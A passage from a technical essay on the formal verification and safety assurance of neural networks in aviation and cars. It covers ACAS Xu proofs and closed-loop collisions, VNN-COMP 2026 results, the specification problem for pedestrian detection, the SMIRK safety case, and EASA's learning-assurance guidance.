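The proved properties are narrower than their descriptions. Property 3 covers about one part in 40 million of the input space, calculated by multiplying together the shares it covers of the five input ranges. Near head-on encounters matter far more than this figure suggests, but the other properties leave large gaps too. Property 3 also misses some near head-on encounters. It covers only relative headings of at least 3.10 radians, where π (about 3.14) means that the intruder is flying in exactly the opposite direction. Headings run from −π to π, so the property doesn't cover an intruder at −3.12 radians, even though its course is only 2.5 degrees from that of one at 3.12. The mistake resembles the one in the speed limiter's contract, whose author forgot negative speeds. Someone who noticed the gap could close it by adding a second range.

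### Agreement with the table

A more complete requirement would be that the networks always choose the same advisory as the table. Developers can check this for the situations listed in the table without a proof tool, by running the networks on every entry. Even if each score took only one byte, 2 GB would hold about 400 million sets of five scores, and a computer that evaluated a million a second would finish in about seven minutes.

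The table doesn't define scores between its entries, so someone has to decide whether to use the nearest entry or interpolate between several. Katz and colleagues report that the networks can sometimes outperform the table because their outputs vary smoothly, so a disagreement isn't always an error. Developers could instead require that the networks never choose an advisory whose interpolated score is much worse than the best one. This would need a proof, since there are too many inputs between the entries to test them all.

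### Safety in closed loop

Even perfect agreement would apply to only one advisory at a time. In flight, each advisory changes the aircraft's course, which changes the inputs a second later. A safety claim has to cover the whole loop, including how the aircraft turns.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the loop never leads to a near mid-air collision, which they defined as a horizontal distance below 500 feet with no vertical separation. They made the generous assumptions that sensors are perfect, that every advisory is obeyed immediately, and that the intruder flies straight at constant speed. They rounded positions, speeds and headings so that the networks could receive only a finite number of inputs. Then they divided all possible collisions into 1,267,200 groups and worked backwards from each, one second at a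 time. At each step, they calculated where the aircraft must have been a second earlier and ran the networks to check whether the networks would have given the advisory that led from there. A collision can happen if this chain of earlier positions reaches back to the edge of the system's range, about 61,000 feet, and can't happen if no earlier position fits.

Bak and Tran usually found collisions in less than a minute. When they replayed encounters from these chains with the original networks and no rounding, the aircraft still collided. In one encounter, the unmanned aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path. In another, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's bearing jumped from −π to π. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump caused the collision, so the discontinuity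 that leaves a gap in property 3 may also cause errors in the networks' output.

The proof succeeded for an unmanned aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, after 32 minutes and 3.7 million cases. It holds only for the version with rounding, so developers relying on it would have to install the rounding on the aircraft. At 964 feet per second, just below this range, the original networks allowed a collision.

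Simulation alone would have missed many of these cases. Bak and Tran ran a hundred batches of 1.5 million random encounters, each batch as large as the developers' simulation of the original system. When both aircraft were at the same altitude, each batch contained about 17 collisions. When the vertical separation was shrinking, the average was 0.07 collisions per batch, so at least 93 percent of the batches contained none. The slowest intruder in any simulated same-altitude collision flew at 928 feet per second, whereas working backwards had found a collision with an intruder flying at 390.

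In defence of the networks, no advisory system can rule out collisions with a faster intruder that is trying to hit the aircraft. The developers of ACAS X therefore compare the rate of near collisions in simulations with and without the system. This is a sensible measure of benefit, but a system that does well on it can still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened. An assessor who accepts the comparison is also relying on estimated rates, which are subject to all the conditions that apply to railway cameras.

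### Rounding errors and wrong answers

Most proofs about networks treat arithmetic as exact, but computers round. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so adding 3 to 100 million gives 100 million. A network that adds 100 million to its input and then subtracts 100 million would therefore return 0 for an input of 3, even though a proof that assumes exact arithmetic would confirm that it returns its input unchanged.

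The verification tool, Reluplex, also rounds numbers. It may perform millions of steps, and exact arithmetic would make each at least ten times slower, so Katz and colleagues used floating-point numbers. They checked the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recalculated from the original equations if it exceeded 10⁻⁶. They acknowledged that this increases confidence in the answers but does not guarantee that they are correct. Aviation's supplement DO-333 requires soundness, so an Airbus engineer could not have used such a tool in place of tests without further argument. Bak and Tran's method avoids the problem within the tool because it simply runs the networks, although the aircraft's processor may round differently from the one they used.

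The organisers of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, where teams run their tools on the same problems every year, have faced the same difficulty. In earlier years, they accepted a counterexample that violated the input bounds by no more than a small tolerance. For the two-neuron network, a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ would allow x = 1.00005, which gives y = 1.00005 and seems to refute the true property y ≤ 1. One tool could prove a property while another refuted it, with both answers counted as correct. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a stricter rule in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The input must now satisfy the bounds exactly, and a counterexample whose output violates the property only within a tolerance no longer counts against a tool that claims a proof. They concede that the reference computation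 itself rounds, so borderline cases still depend on the software that runs the network.

The language for writing properties was another weakness. Daggitt (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, criticised the first version for lacking a precise syntax and meaning, and for relying on network files whose meaning is informal and keeps changing. The first version would hardly have counted as a formal language under IEC TS 61508-3-2, which requires a fixed syntax. The new version has a formal grammar and can express properties of several networks together, so an engineer could use it to ask whether a network with rounded weights always chooses the same advisory as the original. The properties for all the main benchmarks in 2026 were available in the new version, although tools fell back on the old one for anything they did not recognise.

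### The state of the art in 2026

The competition has grown quickly. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report eight teams and 16 regular benchmarks, each a set of related problems. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois, solved 94 percent of the problems, proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. It combines linear bounds with case splits on a graphics processor.

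The ACAS Xu networks are now easy. Three tools settled all 186 problems, with 139 properties proved and 47 refuted, and had less than two minutes for each. Reluplex had needed an average of 2.7 hours for each network on which it proved property 1. Other benchmarks cover a wide range of sizes and properties:

| Network | Adjustable values | Property | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller for a small drone | 275 | Stable flight | 80 of 80 |
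| Remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000–262,000 | Robustness, monotonicity, expected range | 62 of 62 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Local robustness | 123 of 200 |
| Classifier for small photographs | 3.6 million | Local robustness | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16, a classifier for large photographs | 138 million | Local robustness | 18 of 18 |

Difficulty depends on a network's operations as well as its size. The largest network has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, but transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. The shares don't predict how often a tool would succeed in practice, since the people who propose benchmarks often remove the easy problems.

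A claimed proof counts as correct in the competition unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT claimed proofs for all 200 problems, 77 more than the winner. ACT may be especially good at these problems, but it gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other benchmarks, and the organisers can't tell from the scores whether its proofs are valid. The proposers of the vision transformer benchmark had already removed the images for which they could find counterexamples, so a false proof would be hard to expose. SobolBox, another entrant, claimed 115 proofs on ACAS Xu, and all 115 answers were correct. None was a proof, because SobolBox only samples inputs and searches for the worst output, and its developer calls these answers unsound.

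Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and it finished with no wrong answers. Even α,β-CROWN had one answer rejected, on a benchmark of hidden counterexamples that its own team had proposed. An assessor can't infer that a tool is sound from its good record, whether people or a language model wrote it. It would be better for the tool to output a proof that a small, separate program can check, as in conventional program proof. Ladner and colleagues name this as a longer-term goal for the competition.

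### Why image networks get local robustness instead

Most of the image benchmarks test local robustness, the property in the earlier gloved-hand example, which means that no change to a given input, up to a stated size, alters the answer. Katz and colleagues also tested ACAS Xu for local robustness. At one of the five inputs they tested, changing each value by up to 0.05 could alter the advisory, but changing each by up to 0.025 could not.

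Local robustness is a popular property to prove because anyone can specify it without defining what a pedestrian is. If each of the 3,072 colour values in a tiny photograph may go up or down by one step out of 255, the proof covers more than 10¹⁴⁶⁵ images.

Without a specification of the correct answer, a robustness proof shows only that a network gives the same answer to similar inputs, even if that answer is wrong. For example, a network that answers "no pedestrian" to every image is perfectly robust but never detects a pedestrian.

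Local robustness can't be required for every input, because at some distance the right ACAS Xu advisory changes from "clear of conflict" to a turn, and there a tiny change in the input has to change the advisory. Katz and colleagues therefore expected engineers to set the acceptable size of change separately for different inputs. For a camera, engineers would have to decide when a person is too hidden to count, which is part of the specification that nobody has written.

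Requiring more robustness can also reduce accuracy. Ladner and colleagues list networks trained to make robustness easier to prove. On small photographs from a standard test set, one network was right 83.5 percent of the time, and for 66 percent of the photographs a tool could prove that it stayed right if every colour value changed by up to 2 steps out of 255. A network of the same design, trained for changes of up to 8 steps, was right 57 percent of the time, and its robustness to those changes could be proved for 35 percent of the photographs.

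Some researchers have tried more meaningful changes. One benchmark covers what a robot's camera sees when it moves, and α,β-CROWN settled 99 of its 100 problems, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. Another approach puts a second network in front that generates images from a few numbers. In one such benchmark, the generator produces a picture of a vehicle at a chosen distance, and the property requires the other network's estimate to stay close to that distance. Like the ACAS Xu properties, this one refers to the physical world. α,β-CROWN proved 8 of 21 such properties and refuted 12. A proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, so developers would still have to show that these include what a real camera records.

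Standards bodies have also concentrated on robustness. Tambon and colleagues found that the first part of ISO/IEC 24029, a technical report from 2021, gave background on the robustness of neural networks but no detailed criteria or risk levels. Part 2, from 2023, describes how to select, apply and manage formal methods to prove robustness properties. It can help an assessor judge whether a team carried out such a proof competently.

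### Which tests a proof could displace

Under IEC 61508, developers may reduce module tests where a proof is equivalent to test cases for specific functions. The proof of property 3 can replace any test that places an intruder within the stated bounds and checks that the advisory isn't "clear of conflict". It doesn't cover tests of which way the aircraft should turn, because the property doesn't specify a direction. Developers still need to test response time and run the network on the aircraft's own processor. They also need to simulate whole encounters, because Bak and Tran found collisions in networks that satisfy property 3.

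Replacing these tests entirely, as Airbus did, would require a complete set of requirements, and the ten properties are far from complete. The table could fill most of the gaps. If developers adopted it as the requirement and rounded every input to its nearest entry, they could check all the entries by running the networks. This exhaustive test would be at least as convincing as a proof, because it would include the rounding errors of the real processor. An assessor could then sign a statement that the networks reproduce the table, but would need other evidence to judge the table itself.

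For a pedestrian detector, a robustness proof could replace tests that add slight noise to an already tested photograph, but it could not reduce the number of different photographs the developers need. An assessor who requires 3,000 independent encounters for a low-demand SIL 3 function would still require 3,000, even if a tool had proved the detector robust to slight noise in every frame.

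## Pedestrian detection, which has no complete specification

Engineers could check the ACAS Xu networks against a table of advisories. No such table exists for pedestrians, although almost anyone can point to the people in a photograph of a street. Developers of a pedestrian detector can specify the range at which it must work and how often it may fail, but not exactly what it must detect. Under the car industry's newer standards, developers therefore argue in an assurance case that the detector is safe enough even though its specification is incomplete.

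### Attempts at a definition

Suppose an engineer wants to turn "detect every pedestrian" into a contract and starts by defining a pedestrian as a person on foot. This leaves out someone in a wheelchair and a child on a scooter, and the car must not hit either of them. Changing the definition to "any person who is not in a vehicle" may not help, because the engineer then has to decide whether wheelchairs and scooters are vehicles. A committee could eventually settle such cases one by one.

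The committee would then have a definition of pedestrians in the street, but the detector receives only pixels. The contract needs this form:

for every image x, if P(x) is true, the detector reports a pedestrian

P is a formula about pixel values that must be true of exactly those images that show a pedestrian. The engineer might describe a shape with a head above two legs, but that would exclude a woman in a long coat and include a shop-window dummy. For people partly hidden by parked cars, the engineer might require at least 30 percent of the body to be visible. Calculating that share means identifying the person's pixels and estimating how much of the person is hidden, which already requires a way to recognise pedestrians.

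Reflections and posters are a more basic problem. A bus may carry a life-size photograph of a woman, and from some distances the camera may record the same pixels as it would if she were standing there. The right answer differs between the two cases, but P can assign only one answer to each image. Radar might distinguish the two cases, but the engineer would then need a formula for radar echoes as well.

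*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a National Academies report by an American expert committee, asks how to specify that an image contains a car, but gives no formula. Like TR 5469, it treats the data as a stand-in for the specification. It adds that safety then depends on assuming smoothness, meaning that an input between two training examples should get an answer between their labels. For example, a detector that recognises a man at 20 m and at 30 m should also recognise him at 25 m. This assumption doesn't help it recognise someone in a wheelchair if everyone in the training images is walking. The committee concludes that verification has to rely on testing.

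### What developers can specify

Much of the requirement can still be precise. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published a pedestrian braking system called SMIRK together with its complete safety case. Their requirements include:

| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Identify 93 percent of pedestrians within 80 m |
| Misses | Miss at most 7 percent within 50 m |
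| False positives | At most 1 per 1,000 images within 80 m |
| Speed | Process at least 10 images a second |
| Operating conditions | Rural road, clear daylight, at most 70 km/h |
| Data coverage | Show crossing pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 m |
| Labelling | Draw a box around the whole pedestrian, at most 10 percent larger than necessary in any dimension |

An assessor can check each row once somebody has decided which images contain pedestrians.

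*Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) makes such requirements more exact by splitting each one into a task, such as locating pedestrians at a crossing from 50 m away, and a list of conditions in which the detector must perform it. Testers can then examine each condition separately.

Engineers can also use formal logic to write requirements about probabilities. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) includes an aircraft example in which the system, when in automatic take-off mode, must detect a runway incursion at the next time step with a probability above 0.99. A computer can reason with this formula, but the formula only names "runway incursion" and doesn't define what one looks like. A formal requirement about pedestrians would likewise leave the appearance of a pedestrian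 undefined.

Some limits on a detector's errors follow from physics. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a scenario in which a car approaches a stopped car. The tracking software loses the stopped car after the detector misses it nine times in a row, and five more consecutive misses lead to a crash, so the detector must never miss it fourteen times in a row. If the detector missed the car in 10 percent of images, independently, the probability of fourteen misses in a row would be 10⁻¹⁴. But if one car in 1,000 has a shape that the detector never recognises, the probability is at least 10⁻³.

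Companies often fail to specify even the requirements they could. *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (2026) lists time pressure, weak communication and shifting goals as common causes of incomplete, ambiguous or outdated requirements. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) studies how changes in lighting, weather, and pedestrians' size and clothing can lead a simulated braking system to violate explicit safety requirements.

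### The car example in TR 5469

The first question in the car example of TR 5469, the technical report that introduced the three AI technology classes, is "How to specify pedestrian appearance in an image?" The car has a mission layer, which perceives the road and drives, and a protection layer, which can trigger a safety stop. The example covers only the camera, its neural network and their monitors. The network can cause automatic decisions, so it is at usage level A1.

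According to the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, the developers have to address seven properties:

- specifiability, the subject of the opening question
- interpretability, or insight into the network's design
- generalisation across the range of possible inputs
- domain shift, where the network operates outside the domain of its training data
- robustness to small changes
- diversity, for instance of training data or network designs
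- confidence, or how to use the network's own confidence levels

The example works out only specifiability in detail, and only for the learning stage. In it, developers specify the data set and the labelling policy, including the types of object, the weather, the number of annotators per image and how to treat partly hidden objects. In a sample policy for lane boundaries, two people independently mark each image pixel by pixel, and a third marks a random 10 percent again.

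Developers can specify how annotators will decide what counts as a pedestrian instead of defining the term. This is a sensible substitute because disagreements between annotators show where the concept is vague. Agreement is weaker evidence that the labels are right, since the annotators may all be following the same flawed policy. If the policy tells them to mark only people on foot, for example, they may all follow it correctly and leave out a man in a wheelchair.

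The network is in class II because developers can still identify methods for satisfying the properties. For the data set, these methods are manual curation and active learning, in which the model helps select the images for people to label next.

### How three car standards divide the work

ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a faulty memory chip changing a weight so that the detector misses a pedestrian. The standard has its own grades, called automotive safety integrity levels, which run from A to D.

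A detector can also miss a pedestrian when every part works as designed, for instance because the person is wearing a dark coat at dusk. ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality, covers such shortcomings. It also covers foreseeable misuse, but not deliberate attacks.

Under ISO 21448, developers search for dangerous scenarios instead of relying on a complete specification. They verify that the system handles the known scenarios, then explore its behaviour to find others, which they add to the known ones. They then estimate how likely the system is to encounter a dangerous scenario they have not found. If the remaining risk is too high, they change the system and repeat the process. Developers have the same statistical difficulties with this estimate as the railway assessors, since the missing scenarios are likely to be rare.

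ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies to the AI system itself and builds on ISO 26262. It covers how to derive safety requirements for a learned model, refine the definition of its possible inputs and choose thresholds. It also gives data sets their own life cycle of safety analysis, requirements, design, verification, validation and maintenance. Developers combine the results in an assurance argument and re-evaluate it periodically while the cars are in use. If dark coats turn out to make the detector miss pedestrians, ISO 21448 provides the process for finding the problem, and ISO/PAS 8800 helps developers trace it to the data or the model.

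### Assurance cases and the AMLAS method

Car engineers usually call an assurance case a safety case, and often draw it as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation. The top claim might be that a detector misses few enough pedestrians on rural roads in daylight. Branches could make the same claim separately for adults and children, and end in test results that support it. The tree also records assumptions, for example that simulated pedestrians look enough like real ones.

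The technique tables in IEC 61508 record a committee's decision about which techniques suffice for each SIL. In an assurance case, developers instead have to explain why their evidence is enough, and an assessor can accept the evidence but reject the explanation. This suits learned components, for which nobody has an adequate table, but it leaves developers and assessors without an agreed minimum.

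AMLAS, a method from the University of York, provides a process and reusable argument patterns for such cases. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, introduced it, and Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, published a later account. It has six stages:

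| Stage | What developers do |
|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Describe the component's role, its surroundings and the hazards it could contribute to |
| 2. Requirements | Translate the system's safety requirements into requirements on the model |
| 3. Data | Specify, collect and check data that match those requirements |
| 4. Learning | Train the model and test it internally |
| 5. Verification | Test the model on data that had no influence on training, or use formal methods |
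| 6. Deployment | Integrate the model and test the whole system |

Each stage produces part of the argument, and developers can return to an earlier stage if they find problems. Paterson and colleagues treat the data as an encoding of the specification, so stage 3 serves much of the purpose that a written specification serves in conventional software. They also distinguish safety from reliability. The same detector, with the same miss rate, may be safe in a slow delivery robot and unsafe in a car. AMLAS is for models that developers train on labelled examples before use, and large language models are outside its main scope.

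### SMIRK's requirements and data

In a two-year Swedish project, Borg and colleagues built SMIRK, a system that brakes for pedestrians on simulated country roads. They followed AMLAS throughout, which produced 34 documents, data sets and other items of evidence. When the radar detects an object that the car would reach within four seconds, a neural network called YOLOv5 searches the camera image for pedestrians and draws a box around any it finds. At 70 km/h the car covers 78 m in four seconds, which fits the 80 m range in the requirements.

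The hazard analysis identified two dangers. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, although the driver could still brake, or it might brake for something harmless, which the driver could not counteract. To prevent this "ghost braking", a second network checks whether the contents of the box resemble the training images. This anomaly detector compresses and reconstructs the picture. It usually reconstructs unfamiliar objects badly, so SMIRK rejects a picture if the error is too large. Once SMIRK rejects an object, it stays rejected for the rest of the encounter.

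The data had to include every type of pedestrian within the operational design domain. The developers could meet this requirement because the simulator's catalogue had only eight suitable figures: six adults in casual or business clothes, a boy and a male construction worker. Each figure went through 616 scenarios with different speeds, directions and distances. The developers used three figures for training and two for internal tests, and engineers who had not helped to develop the model used the other three for verification. The simulation avoids the problem of defining a pedestrian because every pedestrian in it is one of these eight figures. None of the figures uses a wheelchair, and the requirements exclude people who are sitting or lying on the road.

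The 93 percent accuracy target came from an example in the AMLAS guidance, and the team checked it in feasibility and system tests. How to derive such a target from the accident risk is still a research question. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) addresses this question, after finding that an earlier survey of safety requirements for learned components had not specifically done so.

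### SMIRK's test results

The testers scored each detection by dividing the overlap between the detector's box and the true box by the total area the two cover. A score below 0.5 counts as a false positive. For example, if both boxes are 20 pixels wide and 60 high, but the detector's is 10 pixels too far to the right, they overlap in 600 pixels and cover 1,800, for a score of 0.33. The detection counts as a false positive even though the box is on a real person and braking would be right.

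On the verification images within 80 m, the anomaly detector had these effects:

| | YOLOv5 alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | 330 | 23 |
| Missed pedestrians | 210 | 2,972 |
| Share of pedestrians missed | 0.14% | 2.0% |

The anomaly detector removed 307 false positives and added 2,762 misses. All the additional misses were within 50 m, where there is least time to brake.

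With its anomaly detector, SMIRK missed the construction worker within 80 m in far more images than the child or the woman, although Borg and colleagues call children the most troublesome group. Their counts show that it missed the child in 294 images and the woman in at most 87, which leaves at least 2,591 for the worker. The anomaly detector was trained only on people in casual and business clothes, so it probably rejected the worker because his clothes were different. The two adults appear in almost equal numbers of images, which puts the miss rate for the worker within 50 m at about 9 percent. The average was 3.2 percent, well within the limit of 7 percent. An average can hide a high miss rate for people one would expect to find on a road, such as construction workers, which is why the National Academies recommend verifying performance in each scenario.

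The team then tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians, including four with the construction worker. Six factors gave 2,430 possible combinations, and the 25 scenarios covered every pair of values from any two factors. SMIRK braked in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In the worst case, the pedestrian started 20 m away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, and braking hardly reduced the speed. In 13 further scenarios with the spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids, SMIRK never braked.

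Borg and colleagues tested SMIRK only in the simulator and warn against using it in a real vehicle. They acknowledge that the backgrounds hardly vary and that every pedestrian has the same radar signature. Pedestrians count as "occluded" only when the edge of the image cuts them off, and none stand behind parked cars. With the anomaly detector, SMIRK missed 22 percent of these occluded pedestrians.

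### Arguments that persuade without being sound

A large, orderly safety case can convince readers even if its reasoning is wrong. Its writers usually want approval, so they tend to look for evidence that supports their claims. Argument patterns save effort, but they can make it easy to fill in a template without asking whether it fits. Paterson and colleagues warn that inappropriate reuse can be dangerous. Borg and colleagues cite earlier work on car perception that left open how to decide when a safety case has covered a concern sufficiently, but they still claim that their evidence for SMIRK is sufficient.

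The SMIRK case contains an error of this kind. One requirement allows the system to miss a pedestrian more than once in at most 1 percent of five-image sequences, but the results table uses a limit of 3 percent. With the anomaly detector, the figure was 2.3 percent, so the test report concludes that SMIRK passed, although it failed the requirement as written.

Defenders of assurance cases can cite independent review. The National Academies want a separate team to verify the system using its own data requirements, and suggest having several teams write the requirements independently. If only one team's list includes wheelchairs, comparing the lists reveals the omission in the others. SMIRK gained its requirements to detect pedestrians of any size and appearance through a formal inspection by reviewers from the partner organisations.

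The project also used the overlap between reviewers' findings to estimate how many problems remained undiscovered. Suppose one reviewer finds 10 problems and another finds 8, with 4 in common. The second reviewer has found 4 of the first's 10, or 40 percent, so the 8 problems are probably about 40 percent of the total, which would be 20. Together the reviewers have found 14, so about 6 remain. The estimate is too low if both reviewers tend to overlook the same problems.

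Assessors can also quantify their confidence. If an argument needs all 34 items of evidence, and an assessor is 99 percent sure of each, with independent doubts, the confidence in the whole is:

0.99³⁴ ≈ 0.71

This is a useful warning about long arguments, but the 99 percent figure is a judgement, and the calculation cannot include a claim that nobody thought to make.

A third safeguard is to record counter-evidence. AMLAS requires a log of erroneous behaviour, and SMIRK's log includes its difficulty detecting distant children and people at the edge of the image. The log is most useful if somebody other than the developers adds to it. Publishing the full case helps even more, because any reader can then compare the requirements with the results. Companies may be reluctant to publish it. SMIRK's industrial partners were so worried about liability that the project largely removed the record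 of who had contributed what.

### Independent review of driverless cars

Operators of driverless cars rarely disclose this much of their safety cases. Waymo (2025) reports that the certification body TÜV SÜD audited how the company manages and assesses its safety case. The auditors read policy documents, interviewed staff, and confirmed that the programme follows an industry guide to assessing safety cases and the assurance standard ISO 15026-2. Waymo reports no finding on how often its cars fail to detect a pedestrian. The audit is good evidence that Waymo has a disciplined process for building its safety argument, but outsiders learn little from it about whether the argument is right.

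Regulators have also chosen safety cases. In June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two sets of rules for automated driving. The rules require an audited safety management system and, according to UN News (2026), strict credibility criteria for test environments, including virtual ones. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a co-chair of the working group said the drafts rely more on the management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on pass/fail tests.

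The draft rules compare the system with a "competent and careful human driver", a phrase quoted in Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. This avoids having to define a pedestrian, because people can judge what such a driver would have noticed. But they may disagree about a person in a dark coat at dusk, and an assessor still has to decide how many such cases to examine. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA welcomes the rules as a beginning but cautions against treating them as a definitive validation of the technology.

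The proposed US SELF DRIVE Act would require manufacturers to develop a safety case and make it available to regulators, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. In testimony on an earlier draft, Brooks (2026), of the Center for Auto Safety, objected that companies could deploy vehicles commercially without even a minimal federal safety evaluation. According to Smart Cities Dive, Brooks also objected that manufacturers would not have to submit their safety cases routinely. An error like the one in SMIRK's results table could then remain in a company's files until a crash prompted someone to check them.

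## Learned functions in aircraft under EASA's guidance

Car regulators have turned to safety cases, but aviation authorities want to keep their existing system, in which a standard lists objectives and the developer shows compliance with each. Under that system, developers can already use formal proof in place of unit tests for conventional code. Nobody can prove most learned components correct in the same way, so the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has drawn up new objectives for data and training, and for now excludes the most critical functions.

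### Development assurance levels

Aviation engineers first ask what would happen if a function failed. The worst effect determines the development assurance level (DAL) of the function and of the software and hardware items that carry it out:

| Level | Worst effect of failure | Permitted probability per flight hour, large aeroplanes | What tests must exercise under DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | Each condition's independent effect on a decision |
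| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major: much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | Every statement |
| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | No coverage of the code required |
| E | None | – | – |

DO-178C sets 71 objectives for software at level A and 26 at level D. The probabilities in the table apply to the failure as a whole, and their calculation includes no figure for software. EASA explains in the concept paper containing its guidance that aviation does not quantify software reliability. If developers follow recognised methods, authorities accept that the risk of a dangerous error is low enough.

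A DAL is therefore closer to systematic capability than to a SIL. Both reflect how rigorously the developers worked, and neither gives the software a failure figure. A SIL applies to a whole safety function and limits how often it may fail dangerously. A DAL depends mainly on severity, while a SIL also depends on how often the hazard arises, which is why the storage tank needed a better cut-off once it was likely to overfill every year.

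### Traceability and structural coverage

DO-178C relies heavily on tracing requirements to code and on structural coverage. As with the pedestrian detector, both lose most of their meaning for trained weights, according to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer of Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace. Nobody can link an individual weight to a requirement, and a single test can reach 100 percent coverage.

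Testers could make coverage more demanding by treating each ReLU neuron as a decision with two outcomes, positive and zero. But two well-chosen inputs might produce both outcomes in every neuron, while an ACAS Xu network has 2³⁰⁰ conceivable combinations of outcomes, so testers with full coverage would still know almost nothing about most of the network's behaviour.

EASA replaces the missing trace with one through the data. Developers must be able to trace every data set back to its source and repeat each operation on it. An investigator can then find out which images were used to train a network, but not which weights make it recognise a wet runway. To guard against unintended behaviour, EASA asks for a final check that the tests cover the requirements and the operating conditions, and for explanations of how the model produces its results.

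### Which applications EASA admits

The second issue of EASA's concept paper, published in March 2024, covers two levels of AI. At level 1, the system assists a person who makes the decisions, for example by suggesting a radio frequency. At level 2, the system can decide and act while a person oversees it and can override it. For example, it may continue an automatic landing that the pilot can abort. This issue does not cover level 3, where the human role is limited or absent.

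Criticality imposes a separate limit:

| Technique | Highest level admitted in an airborne learned component |
|---|---|
| Supervised learning, from labelled examples | C |
| Unsupervised learning, from unlabelled data | D |
| Reinforcement learning, by trial and error | Not yet covered |
| Learning that continues in operation | Not accepted |

The limit for a level C failure, 10⁻⁵ per hour, is the least strict in the SIL 1 band for continuous operation. The most critical learned function that EASA will consider therefore falls roughly at the bottom of the SIL scale, although the two scales are not equivalent.

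Developers of conventional systems can sometimes use redundancy to justify giving an item a lower level than the function it supports. EASA does not allow this reduction for items within a learned component. A company therefore cannot replace a level B network with two level C networks inside the same component and rely on their independence. Keeping a pilot in charge does not automatically make a learned function acceptable either. If a pilot landing in fog relied on a learned display and a wrong indication could be hazardous, the function would be at level B and EASA would not accept it.

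### Learning assurance, from the operating domain to the processor

EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss start-up, introduced a framework called learning assurance in a joint study, as Aviation Week reported in *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft*. It consists of planned work to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs well enough on new inputs. EASA draws the process as a W, with the usual requirements and system verification on the outer strokes and data management, training and model checks on the inner ones.

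Developers begin by specifying the operational design domain of the learned component. For a camera used to detect runways, they might specify ranges for distance, approach angle, visibility, height of the sun and blur from vibration. The system has to detect when an input lies outside these ranges and respond safely. Detection is simple for a few sensor readings but much harder for images. The National Academies point out that the detector for out-of-domain inputs may itself be a learned component that makes errors, and that novelty detection is never perfect. A network trained to distinguish familiar objects may not use the feature that makes a new object different.

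EASA then sets requirements for the data, including their accuracy, origin, labelling and completeness. One way to check completeness is to divide each parameter's range into intervals and count the examples in every combination. With ten intervals for each of the five runway parameters, there are 100,000 combinations. A million images would provide an average of ten for each, but aircraft usually approach at about the same angle, so most combinations might have none. EASA's final check on performance is less demanding because it requires coverage only of all pairs of parameters, and about 120 well-chosen situations are enough for that. Neither check covers what surrounds the runway. EASA acknowledges that nobody can codify every possible background, and that judging completeness usually takes extensive expert work.

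The developers divide the data into a training set, a validation set for comparing versions of the model, and a test set. For safety-related applications, the test set must share no examples with the others. If the developers change the model to address a weakness they found in testing, they may need a new test set, because they have used the old one to design the model.

Before training, the developers record their choice of model and how the loss function relates to the performance they need. This should expose decisions such as the weight w that the blade manufacturer gave to missed hands. After training, they measure the model's performance on the test set and check that its output remains stable when sensor noise changes the input. They also test it on edge cases, in bad weather, and with inputs that are outside the domain or deliberately misleading.

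Finally, developers convert the frozen model into a program for the aircraft's processor. Existing rules cover that program, but developers must also show that the conversion preserved the model's properties. EASA expects this to require specific verification methods, such as formal methods, which are suited to comparing two versions of a network. The processor may be a bigger obstacle. Most large networks run on graphics processors, where tasks can interfere with each other in complex ways and timing can be unpredictable. Existing aviation guidance does not address these problems.

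If developers cannot meet every objective for assurance or explanation, EASA lets them address the remaining risk by other means, but those means cannot make up for an incomplete safety assessment.

### The runway study and its generalisation bounds

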